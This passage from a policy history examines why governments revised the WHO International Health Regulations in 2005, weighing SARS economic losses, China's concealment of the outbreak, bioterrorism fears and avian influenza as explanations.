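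Keogh-Brown and Smith give a far higher number, 5.3 billion Canadian dollars for hotels and food services alone. This is hard to believe next to the Naylor report's $350 million for tourism. They may have added up monthly shortfalls in Statistics Canada's figures for output by industry, which are published at annual rates, and this would make their total twelve times too large. A twelfth of it is about $440 million, which would be plausible. Even if this explanation is wrong, the larger number is a poor basis for any argument about Canada's motives.

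Keogh-Brown and Smith say that their data cannot separate the effects of SARS from those of the policies against it, so it is unclear how much of the Canadian loss came from WHO's travel advisory rather than from the disease. The dates give a partial answer. WHO advised against non-essential travel to Toronto on 23 April and withdrew the advice within a week, but business in Canadian hotels and restaurants was down from March to September. Visitors therefore began to stay away before the advisory and continued to do so for months after WHO lifted it.

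Further infections also contributed to the long decline. WHO took Toronto off its list of affected areas on 14 May, and hospitals relaxed their precautions. The virus had continued to spread unnoticed among a few patients and visitors, and it infected another 79 people (Braden, Dowell and colleagues, *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity*, 2013). An advisory can also damage a city's reputation after it is lifted, and the monthly figures do not rule out that this happened in Toronto.

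The Asian figures allow a better comparison, because WHO advised travellers to stay away from some places and not others. These are the changes in tourist arrivals from a year earlier in the Asian Development Bank's July report:

| Destination | April 2003 | May 2003 | WHO advice to postpone travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | −65% | −68% | From 2 April |
| Taiwan | −51% | −82% | From May |
| Singapore | −67% | −71% | None |
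| Malaysia | −59% | −59% | None |
| Thailand | −45% | −55% | None |

Singapore lost as large a share of its visitors as Hong Kong, though WHO never advised people to postpone trips to Singapore. Malaysia had only five cases but lost more than half of its visitors. Taiwan's decline became much steeper in the month WHO extended its travel advice to cover Taipei, but a large hospital outbreak was spreading there at the same time.

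This is a crude test, because WHO had named Singapore as an affected area in March, some governments issued their own travel advice, and tourists visiting several Asian countries will cancel the whole trip. Even so, it suggests that most of the travellers who stayed away would have done so without the advisory. If that also holds for Toronto, the advisory accounts for a fairly small part of Canada's loss. Canadian ministers may well have believed otherwise, and they would have negotiated on that basis.

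### Did the losses drive the revision?

Governments had alarming figures by the time the Assembly voted in May 2003. The Cabinet Office of Japan cited the Asian Development Bank's estimate in a note, and the Australian Treasury's *The economic impact of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* forecast that East Asia would lose between half a percentage point and one point of growth. Between 17 April and 21 May, the authorities in Singapore, Hong Kong, China, Taiwan and Malaysia announced relief packages worth about $7.6 billion in total, much of it for airlines, hotels and other travel businesses. These industries had lost revenue that a recovery elsewhere in the economy would not restore, so they had good reason to complain to their governments.

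The economic explanation therefore fits the mood of May 2003 quite well, but it fits the negotiations of 2004 and 2005 less well because the affected economies had recovered by then. The Australian Treasury had expected the disruption to be short, and in July 2003 the Asian Development Bank described the likely effect on the region's growth as moderate. A government still worried about costs in November 2004 was probably worried about the next outbreak. That worry is a reasonable economic motive, close to Lee and McKibbin's case of recurring epidemics, but it doesn't depend on how much SARS had cost, and avian influenza could also have caused it.

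Two of the five hardest-hit economies could not negotiate or vote as WHO members, because Hong Kong had no seat of its own at the Assembly and Taiwan was not a member. The other three were China, Singapore and Canada. Most other members had lost almost nothing, by both Lee and McKibbin's estimates and later ones. Since WHO wanted a consensus, the losses of three governments cannot explain why about 190 others agreed. They could explain why a few governments pushed harder than the rest, or why others feared similar losses in the future.

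The content of the 2005 text gives the explanation mixed support. A government that had lost money because another country was slow to report an outbreak would want wider duties to report and to build surveillance. A warning from Guangdong in December 2002 might have saved Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto most of their losses. Allowing WHO to use unofficial reports also makes economic sense. Brahmbhatt and Dutta review models in which a government chooses whether to reveal an outbreak, and is less tempted to hide it when there are more other sources of information. If neighbours are likely to find out anyway, a government that stays silent suffers their restrictions and also loses credibility.

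But governments that were mainly trying to avoid such losses would probably have included more financial support in the 2005 text. Keogh-Brown and Smith suggest partly compensating countries for the losses they suffer when they report an outbreak. The text has no such scheme, and its limits on excessive trade and travel restrictions are weak. Lee and McKibbin thought their figures strongly supported investing in public health in China and poorer countries. The text requires every state to build the necessary capacity but creates no fund for it, and fewer than a fifth of member states had met the requirement by the deadline of June 2012, according to Braden and colleagues. Each government may simply have hoped that others would pay, which can happen even when all of them take the losses seriously.

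The weak limits on restrictions are easier to explain, because most of the SARS losses came from private decisions, such as tourists choosing not to fly, that rules for governments cannot reverse. For a country that feared another such year, early detection of outbreaks was more useful than a legal claim against its neighbours' border controls.

The losses were also a reason to restrain WHO. The most direct evidence that delegations had costs in mind is the paragraph of the May 2003 resolution on SARS that asked WHO to limit the economic damage when it classified areas as affected. The resolution does not link those costs to the duty to report.

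There is less evidence for the other direction. Braden and colleagues, most of whom worked at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, write that SARS had a "dramatic effect on global travel and business" and that the experience made finishing the revision more urgent. They don't say whether this was because of the costs, the deaths or how fast the disease spread, and they cite no government's statement. The economists who measured the losses weren't trying to explain how anyone voted.

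The records of the Assembly's debates and of the working group, especially the statements of Canada, Singapore and China, are the best evidence for whether economic losses led states to reform the rules. The case would be stronger if one of these delegations had cited its losses when it asked for a shorter deadline or a wider duty to report. If Canada brought up Toronto's empty hotels only when the group discussed WHO's recommendations, the losses would explain the safeguards in the new text but not the decision to write it.

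## The case of China: concealment, lost reputation and changed policy

China lost money in 2003, as Canada and Singapore did, but unlike them it was also accused of hiding the outbreak and letting it spread. It is easy to document that China was blamed, but much harder to show that the blame changed its position on the revision.

### From Guangdong to the Politburo

Health workers in Guangdong noticed the disease within about a month of the first case. A chapter by the political scientist Yanzhong Huang in the Institute of Medicine volume on SARS traces what happened to their reports. Experts went to the city of Heyuan on 2 January 2003 and concluded that a virus was responsible. A second team finished a report on 27 January. It was marked top secret, and for three days nobody authorised to open it was available at the provincial health bureau. The bureau then sent hospitals a bulletin, but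 most of their staff were away for the Chinese New Year. Under the state secrets rules, any outbreak was secret until the Ministry of Health or a body it had authorised announced it, so doctors and journalists who spoke out risked punishment.

News of the outbreak got out anyway, by text message and e-mail. Fidler (2004) recounts in *SARS, Governance and the Globalization of Disease* that WHO first asked the government about the outbreak on 10 February, the day its Beijing office received an e-mail from a former employee's son. Guangdong officials announced 305 cases the next day, and the city government of Guangzhou said the illness was under control. On 23 February the provincial propaganda bureau stopped the press from reporting on it. A WHO-led team entered China the same day, according to *Disease Diplomacy* (Davies, Kamradt-Scott and Rushton, 2015), but the government did not let WHO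 experts into Guangdong until early April.

By March the disease was spreading in Beijing, where the National People's Congress was about to install a new government. Military hospitals briefed their staff on the danger and told them to keep quiet. On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, said that the capital had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at a military hospital, wrote to two television stations accusing the minister of lying. Neither station used the letter, but *Time* magazine put the story on its website on 9 April. WHO's experts got into Beijing's military hospitals that day. Clark, writing that summer, says that during a WHO visit at least 31 patients were driven around the city in ambulances, while 40 more were in a hotel.

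Davies and colleagues give the competing figures:

| Period and place | Official figure | Other figure |
|---|---|---|
| To 28 February, mainly Guangdong | 305 cases, 5 deaths | At least 792 cases and 31 deaths, from WHO's China office (includes Beijing and Shanxi) |
| Early April, Beijing | 12 cases | At least 60 in military hospitals, from Jiang |
| 16 April, Beijing | 37 cases | 100 to 200, from WHO's China office |

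On 16 April WHO's representative in China, Henk Bekedam, told reporters that "the international community does not trust their figures". The next day the Standing Committee of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, warned officials against covering up cases. On 20 April the government announced the dismissal of Zhang and of Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong. Within days it disclosed 295 previously unreported cases in the capital, and by May Beijing had reported more than 2,000 confirmed or suspected cases.

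China's government concealed the outbreak, but it was not fully united. In Huang's account, Beijing's city authorities also hid their numbers from the Party leadership, and the army withheld its figures from the health ministry until mid-April. On 2 April a cabinet meeting under the premier, Wen Jiabao, declared SARS under effective control, based on a ministry briefing. The leaders may not have wanted to look closely because they had a Congress to get through. But they had also been badly informed, which gave them a reason to reform disease reporting regardless of foreign opinion.

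### Blame without a broken rule

The 1969 Regulations did not require China to report SARS, and China's own list of notifiable diseases did not include atypical pneumonia. Fidler asks whether China might have broken customary international law, the binding rules that develop from what states consistently do. He considers and rejects an analogy with the duty to prevent pollution from harming other countries. Governments had dealt with outbreaks through treaties, and they had failed to report even the listed diseases so often that their behaviour could not establish a general duty.

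In *The Case Against China* (2006), Reader argues instead that China did have a legal duty to report SARS. Reader concedes that the Regulations alone did not cover the disease, but finds a duty to report in good faith in China's commitment to the right to health under a United Nations covenant. Reader also suggests that other governments' openness during SARS may have created a customary rule. This second argument is weak because it would hold China to a rule that emerged from the same outbreak. The covenant is a better basis, but a general promise about health is much less specific than a duty to send WHO case numbers. Fidler's reading seems sounder.

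Governments still blamed China, partly because nearly every other affected government had reported its cases without being obliged to. In May, for example, Singapore was about to come off WHO's list of affected areas when doctors found one more case. The government reported it, and Singapore stayed on the list for almost three more weeks.

The victims abroad also mattered. Reader quotes a Chinese scientist whose colleagues in France had said that they might understand the Tiananmen Square crackdown as an internal affair, but that this failure had cost lives around the world. China's concealment was also exposed. As Fidler points out, many governments had hidden outbreaks before, but China tried to do so when mobile phones and the internet made this far harder, and two years after the Assembly had approved WHO's use of unofficial reports.

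Davies and colleagues see the criticism of China as a sign that governments already shared a new norm of openness. Their best evidence is that China never told WHO it had no right to ask, as a government with the law on its side normally would. But WHO's public complaint in April was about false figures, and people objected to lying long before anyone expected governments to report every dangerous outbreak. The criticism would be better evidence of a new norm if China had stayed silent rather than giving false figures.

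Criticism had also failed to change China's behaviour shortly before SARS. The UN's AIDS programme had criticised Chinese censorship about HIV, but in 2002 the authorities still detained an activist, Wan Yanhai, for circulating official information about the epidemic. SARS spread faster and threatened foreigners directly, so China faced other kinds of pressure as well as damage to its reputation.

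### China's position in the negotiations

There is little evidence that China obstructed the revision before SARS. Its early written comments show only that it took part, since governments comment on proposals they support as well as those they oppose. The nearest thing to an objection came in May 2001, when the Assembly endorsed WHO's outbreak network. Davies and colleagues write that China's representative was the only one who did not support it unreservedly. But the resolution passed, and other members also had doubts about reform. Fidler notes that the 1998 draft did not win wide approval among WHO's members.

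*China's position in negotiating the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Huang, 2014), which also covers the Regulations, gives the fullest account of the later talks and draws partly on interviews. Huang argues that SARS gave China a strong incentive to repair its image, and that its leaders learned they could not handle such an emergency alone. China sent 12 delegates to the working group in November 2004, 15 in February 2005 and 17 in May, while India sent three each time.

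Domestic politics made cooperation easier. The health ministry led China's delegation, which came from only three agencies, and none of them stood to lose from the new rules. The health and quarantine agencies could even use the duty to build surveillance to ask for larger budgets. In the tobacco talks, by contrast, China's delegation had included the state tobacco monopoly, which fought to weaken the text.

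The delegates still defended China's control over information and access. At first they argued vehemently against a list of specific diseases, because it might force China to disclose information that would hurt its interests. They resisted letting WHO teams enter a country without its consent, and joined many other Asian governments in trying to limit the role of non-governmental organisations in the talks.

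China conceded on the list, which includes SARS in the final text. This is a guess about motive, but a government trying to repair its reputation after 2003 could hardly have opposed that. China got what it wanted on access, but so did the many other governments that had insisted on consent.

China's most interesting concession was to accept WHO's use of unofficial reports, which was close to what it had held back from endorsing in 2001. Its negotiators said they would rather WHO dealt with such "rumours", and accepted the article once the wording became "sources other than notifications or consultations". This looks like a real change, but China gave up fairly little, because WHO had already used such reports against it in 2003 without needing its agreement. China also gained a chance to respond first, since the new text requires WHO to consult the government concerned before acting on these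 reports.

### Taiwan

China gave up very little on Taiwan, which it regards as part of its territory. During the outbreak it kept WHO's experts out of Taiwan until May 2003, according to Clark. In November 2004 Nicaragua proposed letting non-members of WHO join the Regulations, and the other governments rejected this. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, told the closing session that health was very important but that sovereignty and territorial integrity mattered more, and warned that the Regulations would have "no universality without China's participation".

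Taiwan's diplomats had put their hopes in the words "universal application". The Taipei Times (2005) describes them waiting in a Geneva corridor in May 2005 while delegates discussed the text, the day after the Assembly rejected Taiwan's ninth bid for observer status. China accepted the phrase after pressing for further principles, such as respect for sovereignty, and after the drafters changed "all countries" to "all people". It also signed a memorandum with WHO's Secretariat that let Taiwanese experts take part in technical work under restrictive procedures. In a speech reported in UNPO's *Taiwan Membership Rejected by World Health Organisation*, China's health minister presented this as proof of goodwill, while calling the determination to defend sovereignty unshakable.

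The dispute continued after the negotiation ended. In January 2008 WHO (2008) circulated a letter from China that dismissed a draft resolution on applying the Regulations as politically motivated. El Salvador, which recognised Taiwan at the time, and a few other countries had proposed the resolution.

Taiwan complicates the evidence about reputation. China needed to attend the negotiations to keep Taiwan out, so its large delegations are not simply a sign of remorse. Sha's warning also suggests that the government knew how much others needed its signature. But the wish to exclude Taiwan cannot explain why China accepted wider reporting duties, because it could have fought over Taiwan and the disease list at the same time.

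### Unrest, money and a new leadership

Wen told a cabinet meeting during the epidemic that the people's health, reform, development, stability, the national interest and China's international image were all at stake. That list could support almost any theory of China's motives. The reversal of April 2003 and China's conduct in the negotiations may have had different motives, so they are best considered separately.

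Fear of unrest is a good explanation for China's change of policy in April. About 41% of city residents had heard of the disease through unofficial channels while the authorities still banned public discussion of it, and Huang calls SARS the leadership's most severe social and political crisis since 1989. Even after the government admitted the extent of the outbreak, thousands of people near Tianjin ransacked a building they believed would house SARS patients. The dates are also a reason not to give WHO's rebuke too much credit, since Wen was already calling the situation grave on 13 April, three days before Bekedam spoke. But the government could have calmed its citizens without agreeing to report future outbreaks to WHO, so fear of unrest does little to explain its conduct in Geneva.

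Clark puts more weight on investment. Guangdong competed with other provinces for foreign capital and Beijing wanted it to keep coming, so officials hid the bad news. When that failed, they had the same reason to be open, because investors were wary of a country whose rulers had deceived them. Investment held up well in May 2003, but leaders could not have known in April that it would. The political scientist Andrew Price-Smith, whose work Davies and colleagues discuss, likewise argues that states controlled SARS and agreed to the revision out of material interest rather than shared norms. These motives are hard to distinguish in China's case, since a reputation for honest figures is worth money and a government may protect it for that reason alone.

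The change of leadership probably made the admission easier, since a new leader can blame subordinates more readily than an old one can. Hu Jintao had become Party leader in November 2002 and president on 15 March 2003, the day of WHO's emergency travel advisory, and could present the dismissals as a fresh start. Clark thinks Hu came out of the crisis stronger. But the handover had also encouraged the silence, since officials did not want to spoil the Congress, and the new government had endorsed the false picture on 2 April. The change of leadership helps explain the timing of the admission, but it explains little about the treaty.

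China's conduct in the tobacco talks is a more serious problem for the reputational explanation. Huang finds that China had wanted to look like a responsible power since the 1990s. In 1999 it was among 59 countries that pledged support for a tobacco treaty. Before the second round of those talks, the State Council told its delegates to work for success, avoid being too critical of the wording and keep Taiwan from using the forum. China's conduct in 2004 and 2005 largely fit those instructions. SARS probably made China more active and open resistance more embarrassing, but China was already willing to negotiate binding health rules before the outbreak.

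### How much of the change lasted

China substantially reformed its domestic disease reporting. In May 2003 the State Council issued rules requiring officials to report public health emergencies truthfully and on time. Zhou (2024), in *HIV/AIDS, SARS, and COVID-19*, describes the internet-based system that followed in 2004. It covered 37 diseases and let hospitals report directly to the national disease control centre and the health ministry, bypassing the local officials who had delayed news of the outbreak in Guangdong.

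China's spending on the system is better evidence of changed priorities than a speech, but the system sent information up to the central government, which could still decide what to tell everyone else. On the day the emergency rules came out, a Beijing newspaper warned that people who spread "rumours" about SARS could go to prison for up to five years. Huang pointed out at the time that making local officials personally answerable for case numbers also gave them a new reason to falsify the numbers.

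Researchers disagree about how sharp a turning point SARS was for China. Davies and colleagues treat China as the clearest example of a government that broke the new norm and later followed it. Zhou also calls SARS a "watershed", though mainly for global health governance. He shows that foreign aid for HIV programmes had also been drawing China into international cooperation. Zhou's account of gradual, uneven change fits the tobacco talks better.

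COVID-19 was a fairly direct test, because this time China had a legal duty to report. WHO learned of the cluster in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website and from ProMED, an online outbreak-reporting service. It asked the government for confirmation on 1 January and received details on 3 January. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome about a week later. The world knew of the outbreak within about a month of the first known cases, compared with nearly three months for SARS. But Wuhan police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues, and officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

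The change lasted in part. News travelled faster, and the government shared some vital scientific information early, but local officials still had reasons to suppress a warning. One outbreak is a rough test, especially as Zhou thinks rivalry with the United States had complicated China's response. China's position on access for WHO had hardly changed. Health Policy Watch reported that, during talks on strengthening WHO after the pandemic began, China asked to delete a paragraph on rapid access to outbreak sites. It had resisted much the same idea in 2004.

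### One government and some 190 others

China's agreement mattered more than most states' because several epidemics had started there, and a reporting system without China would have had a large gap. Davies and colleagues draw on the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who argue that a norm spreads quickly once about a third of states adopt it, or once the states that could wreck it do. China plausibly belonged to the second group. Its consent may have been necessary for a worthwhile agreement, but that doesn't explain why other states agreed.

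Most other governments had no damaged reputation to repair. Some may have feared being caught as China was, while others may have feared that a neighbour would hide the next epidemic from them. Both motives would have led to the same vote in May 2005, but they should have led to different demands during the drafting. Governments that feared exposure would have sought safeguards against WHO, as China did, while those that feared their neighbours would have wanted WHO to have more power to investigate. Many governments insisted that WHO visits require their consent, which suggests that they shared China's caution even though they had not been disgraced.

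## Timing and text: bioterrorism after 2001 and avian influenza in 2004

Most governments had no reputation to repair after SARS, but two other threats could have worried all of them. In October 2001, anthrax spores sent in letters through the American post killed five people. In January 2004, Vietnam and Thailand reported human infections with H5N1, a strain of avian influenza that was spreading through Asian poultry. The tests for each threat are whether the fear arose early enough to explain a change of pace and whether it influenced the texts.

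### Fear of biological weapons before 2001

Governments were worried about biological weapons before they asked for the revision. The first Iraq war revealed stockpiles of biological and chemical weapons in 1991, and a year later Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological programme throughout the Cold War. In March 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway, and was also found to have biological agents at its headquarters. The Assembly voted for the revision less than two months later. Davies and colleagues write that these events were fresh in delegates' minds.

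Fear of weapons quite likely contributed to the mandate for the revision, but the reasons on record are different. According to WHO's report of December 2002, the Assembly acted because infectious diseases were returning and air travel was helping to spread them. The WHO officials who ran the revision later said that two natural outbreaks had prompted it, plague in India and Ebola in Zaire. Fear of weapons also didn't speed up the revision, which then missed one deadline after another for six years.

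Bioterrorism more plausibly influenced the scope of the new rules, which cover chemical and radiological dangers as well as infections. But the anthrax letters cannot explain why WHO proposed this wider scope, because it began to widen the rules before the letters were sent. Fidler finds the first sign in a progress report of February 2001, eight months before the letters. In April 2001 the Secretariat also told the Assembly that deliberate use of infectious agents was an increasing possibility. The events of the 1990s might explain the proposal.

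The extension of the rules beyond infectious disease can also be explained without terrorism. Once WHO had replaced lists of diseases and syndromes with a duty to report any dangerous event, it had little reason to limit that duty to infections. The Secretariat later argued that people exposed to a chemical or radioactive substance often fall ill before anyone knows the cause. If the duty covered only infections, officials would have to identify the cause before they knew whether to report, which could take days.

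### What changed after the anthrax letters

The letters had large effects on policy, mostly outside the Regulations. The US government greatly increased spending on biodefence research. In the same year Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States set up the Global Health Security Initiative with the European Commission, to prepare their health services for biological, chemical and nuclear terrorism. This small group of mostly rich states could plan together without persuading WHO's other members.

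According to Davies and colleagues, the first supporters of WHO's outbreak network were poor countries with frequent epidemics, and high- and middle-income countries joined them after the anthrax attacks because they feared bioterrorism. This helped WHO, but supporting the network did not mean supporting new law, since the network already worked without new law.

In May 2002 the Assembly took up the subject in resolution WHA55.16, published as WHO's *Global public health response to natural occurrence, accidental release or deliberate use* (2002). Governments agreed to treat any deliberate use of biological or chemical agents, even a local one, as a global public health threat, and to send expertise and supplies to the country attacked. They also said that WHO was concerned with the health consequences of an incident, whatever the cause.

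The resolution mentions the revision once, listing it with WHO's food safety strategy as an example of activities related to surveillance. It sets no date and does not specify what the new Regulations should contain. It also states that one of the best ways to prepare for deliberately caused disease is to get better at detecting natural disease. This principle was convenient for health ministries, which could use it to request security funding for ordinary laboratories. But it also implied that the Regulations needed no special rule for attacks, and opponents of such a rule made a similar argument three years later.

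The revision slowed down in 2002, which suggests that the anthrax letters were not decisive. In May 2002 WHO planned to submit the text in 2004, but by December the target was 2005. Davies and colleagues think that the attacks of 11 September, the trouble over the Biological Weapons Convention, the "war on terror" and Iraq distracted governments and WHO. Nor did the Secretariat rely on terrorism to win support for the revision. WHO's 2002 paper on the revision lists five main faults of the old Regulations, and none of them concerns deliberate releases.

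The best evidence for the bioterrorism explanation comes from January 2003. The WHO Secretariat's draft resolution of December 2002 had cited WHA55.16 by number, in a list of earlier resolutions about the resurgence of infectious diseases, but had not mentioned terrorism. According to WHO's records, the Executive Board added a recital on new risks from the "potential deliberate use of agents for terrorism purposes". Governments' representatives, not WHO's officials, therefore put terrorism into the resolution, and they added the 2005 date at the same meeting. The date and the recital may well have had the same supporters, but the resolution does not name them. War with Iraq over its supposed weapons was also two months away, and the subject was prominent at the time.

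However, the recital only gave terrorism as a reason for the revision and did not require anyone to act. None of the Board's instructions to the Director-General mentions terrorism or would have had to be written differently without it. SARS had more effect four months later, because it changed what governments asked WHO to do. Brundtland's amendments in WHO's paper of 16 May 2003 left the terrorism recital unchanged, while the new recital on SARS came with practical requests to governments and to WHO.

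One argument for giving bioterrorism more credit is that SARS had this effect only because governments had already learned to think of disease as a security problem. Davies and colleagues hold a similar view, which is plausible but very hard to test. However, much of the security argument concerned natural disease. Davies and colleagues trace it largely to a 1992 US Institute of Medicine report on new and returning infections, which urged the American government to lead the building of a global surveillance system. So some influential Americans wanted better reporting from other countries nine years before the anthrax letters.

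### The dispute over deliberate releases

The Secretariat's draft of January 2004 was the first to put the concern about weapons into legal text. It defined disease as an illness caused by "biological, chemical or radiological sources", and Fidler sees the influence of weapons of mass destruction in that definition. A separate article would have required a government with evidence of a deliberate release on its territory to give WHO all relevant health information, as well as materials and samples, so that WHO could verify what had happened and respond.

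Governments raised two sorts of objection. One was that other organisations and treaties already dealt with nuclear and chemical accidents. WHO commissioned a legal study, with Fidler as main author, which found few conflicts. The Secretariat then changed the provisions that did conflict and added duties to cooperate with the other organisations. This satisfied most governments, and chemical and radiological events stayed within the scope of the Regulations.

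The other objection, about arms control, was much harder to deal with. The United States wanted to keep the article on deliberate releases and proposed amendments to it in November 2004. Brazil wanted it deleted, as did Iran, speaking for the WHO region that covers most of the Middle East. Early in 2005 ten South American countries, including Brazil, agreed on a common position in Montevideo. They argued that a deliberate release that endangered other countries would be notifiable anyway, like any other dangerous event, so they saw no justification for a separate article.

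The South Americans had a good point about the drafting. Governments would have to report a smallpox outbreak under the general rule whether a terrorist or a laboratory accident caused it. The separate article added only a duty to hand over samples and an explicit mention of weapons. The American government presumably wanted the article for those two additions, which also worried its opponents.

The weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention made them worry more. The 1972 convention bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors to check whether states comply. Governments had been negotiating a verification system since the mid-1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Whelan (2008), the Irish diplomat who chaired the working group, writes in *Negotiating the International Health Regulations* that the question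 of deliberate releases brought in the problems caused by "shortcomings in arms control agreements", and names this convention in particular.

If a government gave WHO samples from a suspected release, the results might show that somebody had made a weapon, and possibly identify the maker. WHO would then be doing part of the work of weapons inspectors, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacked, without any of the safeguards that states normally demand for inspections. Delegates were meeting less than two years after the invasion of Iraq, which had been justified partly by suspicion of hidden weapons. WHO also risked losing access to countries, because health ministries let its teams in on the understanding that they come to help with an outbreak and not to collect evidence.

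In December 2004 a panel advising the UN Secretary-General recommended that WHO's Director-General keep the Security Council informed during any suspicious or overwhelming outbreak. It also recommended that the Council, if necessary, send its own experts and order states to cooperate. Whelan calls the threat of Council action "problematic" for talks that were trying to get more than 190 countries to accept binding rules voluntarily. People involved in the talks explained how sensitive the matter was to the officials in New York who were preparing the Secretary-General's response.

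The panel's idea would also have given governments, which already feared for their trade, another reason not to report outbreaks. If a report to WHO could end up before the Security Council, a government with an unexplained cluster of deaths might well have preferred to wait.

Whelan's compromise text of January 2005 left only a few passages in square brackets, including the article on deliberate releases. The definition of disease in WHO's version of that text, which still named biological, chemical and "radionuclear" sources, also stayed in brackets. In mid-February a group of experts under Preben Aavitsland of Norway improved the test for which events to report, but could not settle what to do about outbreaks that were not natural. The working group's second session then nearly finished its work, but progress slowed late on 26 February, partly because some delegations had no instructions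 on the remaining points, and Whelan adjourned the meeting in the early hours.

Delegates came back on 12 May, days before the Assembly opened, with three groups of issues to settle. The first was outbreaks that were not natural. The others were national measures that went beyond WHO's advice, and the closing articles on reservations and entry into force. They finished at about five in the morning on 14 May. The separate article on deliberate releases had gone, and Article 7 stood in its place:

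| | Article proposed in 2004 | Article 7 as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty applies | The government has evidence of an intentional release of a biological, chemical or radiological agent | The government has evidence of an unexpected or unusual event that may be an international emergency, "irrespective of origin or source" |
| What the government must provide | Health information, materials and samples | Health information |

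Delegates also removed the three kinds of agent from the definition of disease and added the same phrase about origin and source. The adopted text does not mention deliberate releases. Its definition of a health measure excludes law enforcement and security measures, which helps keep WHO out of weapons investigations.

Fidler finds Article 7 awkward because it's unclear what it adds to the ordinary duty to notify. That may be why everyone could accept it. On the day of adoption, the United States stated for the record that it understood the Regulations to apply to all health threats, including deliberate ones, a reading Fidler thinks is correct. Brazil and Iran could also truthfully say that the article they opposed was gone. The United States got the coverage it wanted but not the samples, the only substantial thing the general rule didn't already give it.

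Fear of an attack may also have influenced the short list of diseases that governments must report after a single case. The list includes smallpox, which no longer exists in nature, so a new case would almost certainly come from a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. The link to bioterrorism is an inference from the nature of the disease, since a health official might want smallpox on the list for either reason. Anthrax is neither on that list nor among the diseases that officials must always assess, such as pneumonic plague and Ebola. Leaving it out makes medical sense because it rarely passes from person to person, but the omission would be odd if the anthrax letters had strongly influenced the rules.

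Bioterrorism helped keep rich governments interested between 2001 and early 2003, and may have helped get the 2005 date through the Board, but it did not cause the breakthrough. From 2004 it was mainly an obstacle. Fidler counts the dispute over deliberate releases among the difficult issues that prolonged the talks. The delay was short, though, and delegates would probably have needed the May session anyway for the other two groups of issues.

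### Avian influenza and the negotiations of 2004

H5N1 is easier to rule out as the initial cause because the first human cases of 2004 came too late. By then the Assembly had set up the working group, the 2005 deadline had been in place for eight months, and the Secretariat was finishing its full draft, dated 12 January 2004. The strain had also infected people in Hong Kong in 1997, when the revision was already under way, but those infections did not speed it up.

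It is much more plausible that H5N1 kept the revision going. SARS was over by July 2003, and governments tend to lose interest in a danger that has passed. Six months later they faced a new one in the same part of the world. People were catching H5N1 from birds, and the virus could cause a pandemic if it began to pass easily between people. In January 2004, Fidler wrote that the outbreak showed the urgent need for new Regulations, "as did SARS", and he later called it "another boost" to the revision. In 2005, public health experts writing in the *British Medical Journal* similarly presented the new Regulations as protection against pandemic influenza.

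Such statements show that the argument was available while governments were negotiating, but not that it persuaded any delegation. The regional consultations of 2004 ran late, so H5N1 did not speed up that stage. The consultations did produce pressure for a list of diseases.

The January 2004 draft gave officials only the four questions to go by. Davies and colleagues attribute the request for a list mainly to a wish for simple rules about diseases that regularly occur in some countries, a reason unrelated to influenza. But when negotiators worked out the list in late 2004 and early 2005, they included human influenza caused by a new subtype among the four diseases that governments must always report. If avian influenza affected the text, this is the clearest sign of it.

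Listing influenza makes a practical difference when, for example, a poultry farmer falls ill with H5N1. Under the four questions alone, a reluctant government could concede that the case was unusual but argue that one patient was not a serious event and that nothing suggested international spread. If it also persuaded itself that no other country would restrict travel or trade, it would answer yes to only one question and have no duty to notify. With influenza on the list, the government has to report the case without asking the questions.

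It's less certain that the 2004 outbreak led to the entry. Davies and colleagues cite research showing that governments had come to accept influenza as a security threat during the 1990s, so a list might well have included it even without the outbreak. Negotiators also wrote "new subtype" rather than H5N1, so they were thinking about pandemics in general. Still, the timing is consistent with a link, since the draft written before the outbreak had no list and the text that delegates negotiated during it listed influenza.

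Avian influenza may also have influenced the definition of disease for a time. In the January 2004 draft, disease meant "an illness" that could seriously harm people. A year later, WHO's compromise text had "an animal or human illness". The H5N1 outbreaks in poultry could explain the change, but so could SARS, which had already led the Assembly to ask for veterinary experts in May 2003. The adopted definition doesn't mention animals. An infected flock can still count as an event that creates a potential for disease, but the automatic duty to report begins only when a person is infected.

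The poultry trade also gave governments a reason to be less open. As Davies and colleagues point out, the bargain of prompt reporting in return for restraint from other countries is harder to keep when the disease is tied to a traded product. A government that was honest about SARS could hope that travellers would soon return, but one that reported H5N1 in its poultry could expect other countries to stop buying its chickens, often with good reason.

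China had H5N1 in its own poultry in 2004 but did not soften its position on consent for WHO visits. This suggests that fear of a pandemic was not the main cause of reform, since it should have made the governments closest to the outbreak more willing to give WHO access. The new threat may have persuaded China's government that an agreement was worth having without making it less protective of its sovereignty.

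In March 2005 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, also pressed governments to agree on the revision at the Assembly that May. He made the appeal in a report on general UN reform, so it is weak evidence about influenza in particular. The report was only partly helpful to the negotiators, because in it Annan also said he was ready to bring an overwhelming outbreak of disease to the attention of the Security Council, an idea that had alarmed delegates in December.

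Whelan credits SARS with giving the revision its urgency. None of the three groups of issues left for May 2005 was about influenza, which suggests that delegates did not quarrel much over it, as one would expect of a threat that helped the talks along. Unlike bioterrorism, influenza involved no question of who was to blame, so a delegation could support a rule on new strains without wondering whether the rule was aimed at its own laboratories.

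### Early application in 2006

H5N1 affected timing most visibly after the Regulations had been adopted. They were not due to come into force until June 2007, but by early 2006 the virus had reached birds in Europe and Africa. In May 2006 the Assembly adopted resolution WHA59.2, which called on governments to comply immediately, but voluntarily, with the provisions relevant to avian and pandemic influenza.

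There is little doubt about the cause in this case, because the resolution names the threat and limits early application to the rules relevant to it. Similar evidence for 2004 and 2005 would settle the argument about those years, if it existed. The case also shows that governments could act much more easily once a text was ready. In 2006, governments worried about H5N1 only had to bring forward rules they had already accepted, whereas in January 2004 they had just received their first full draft.

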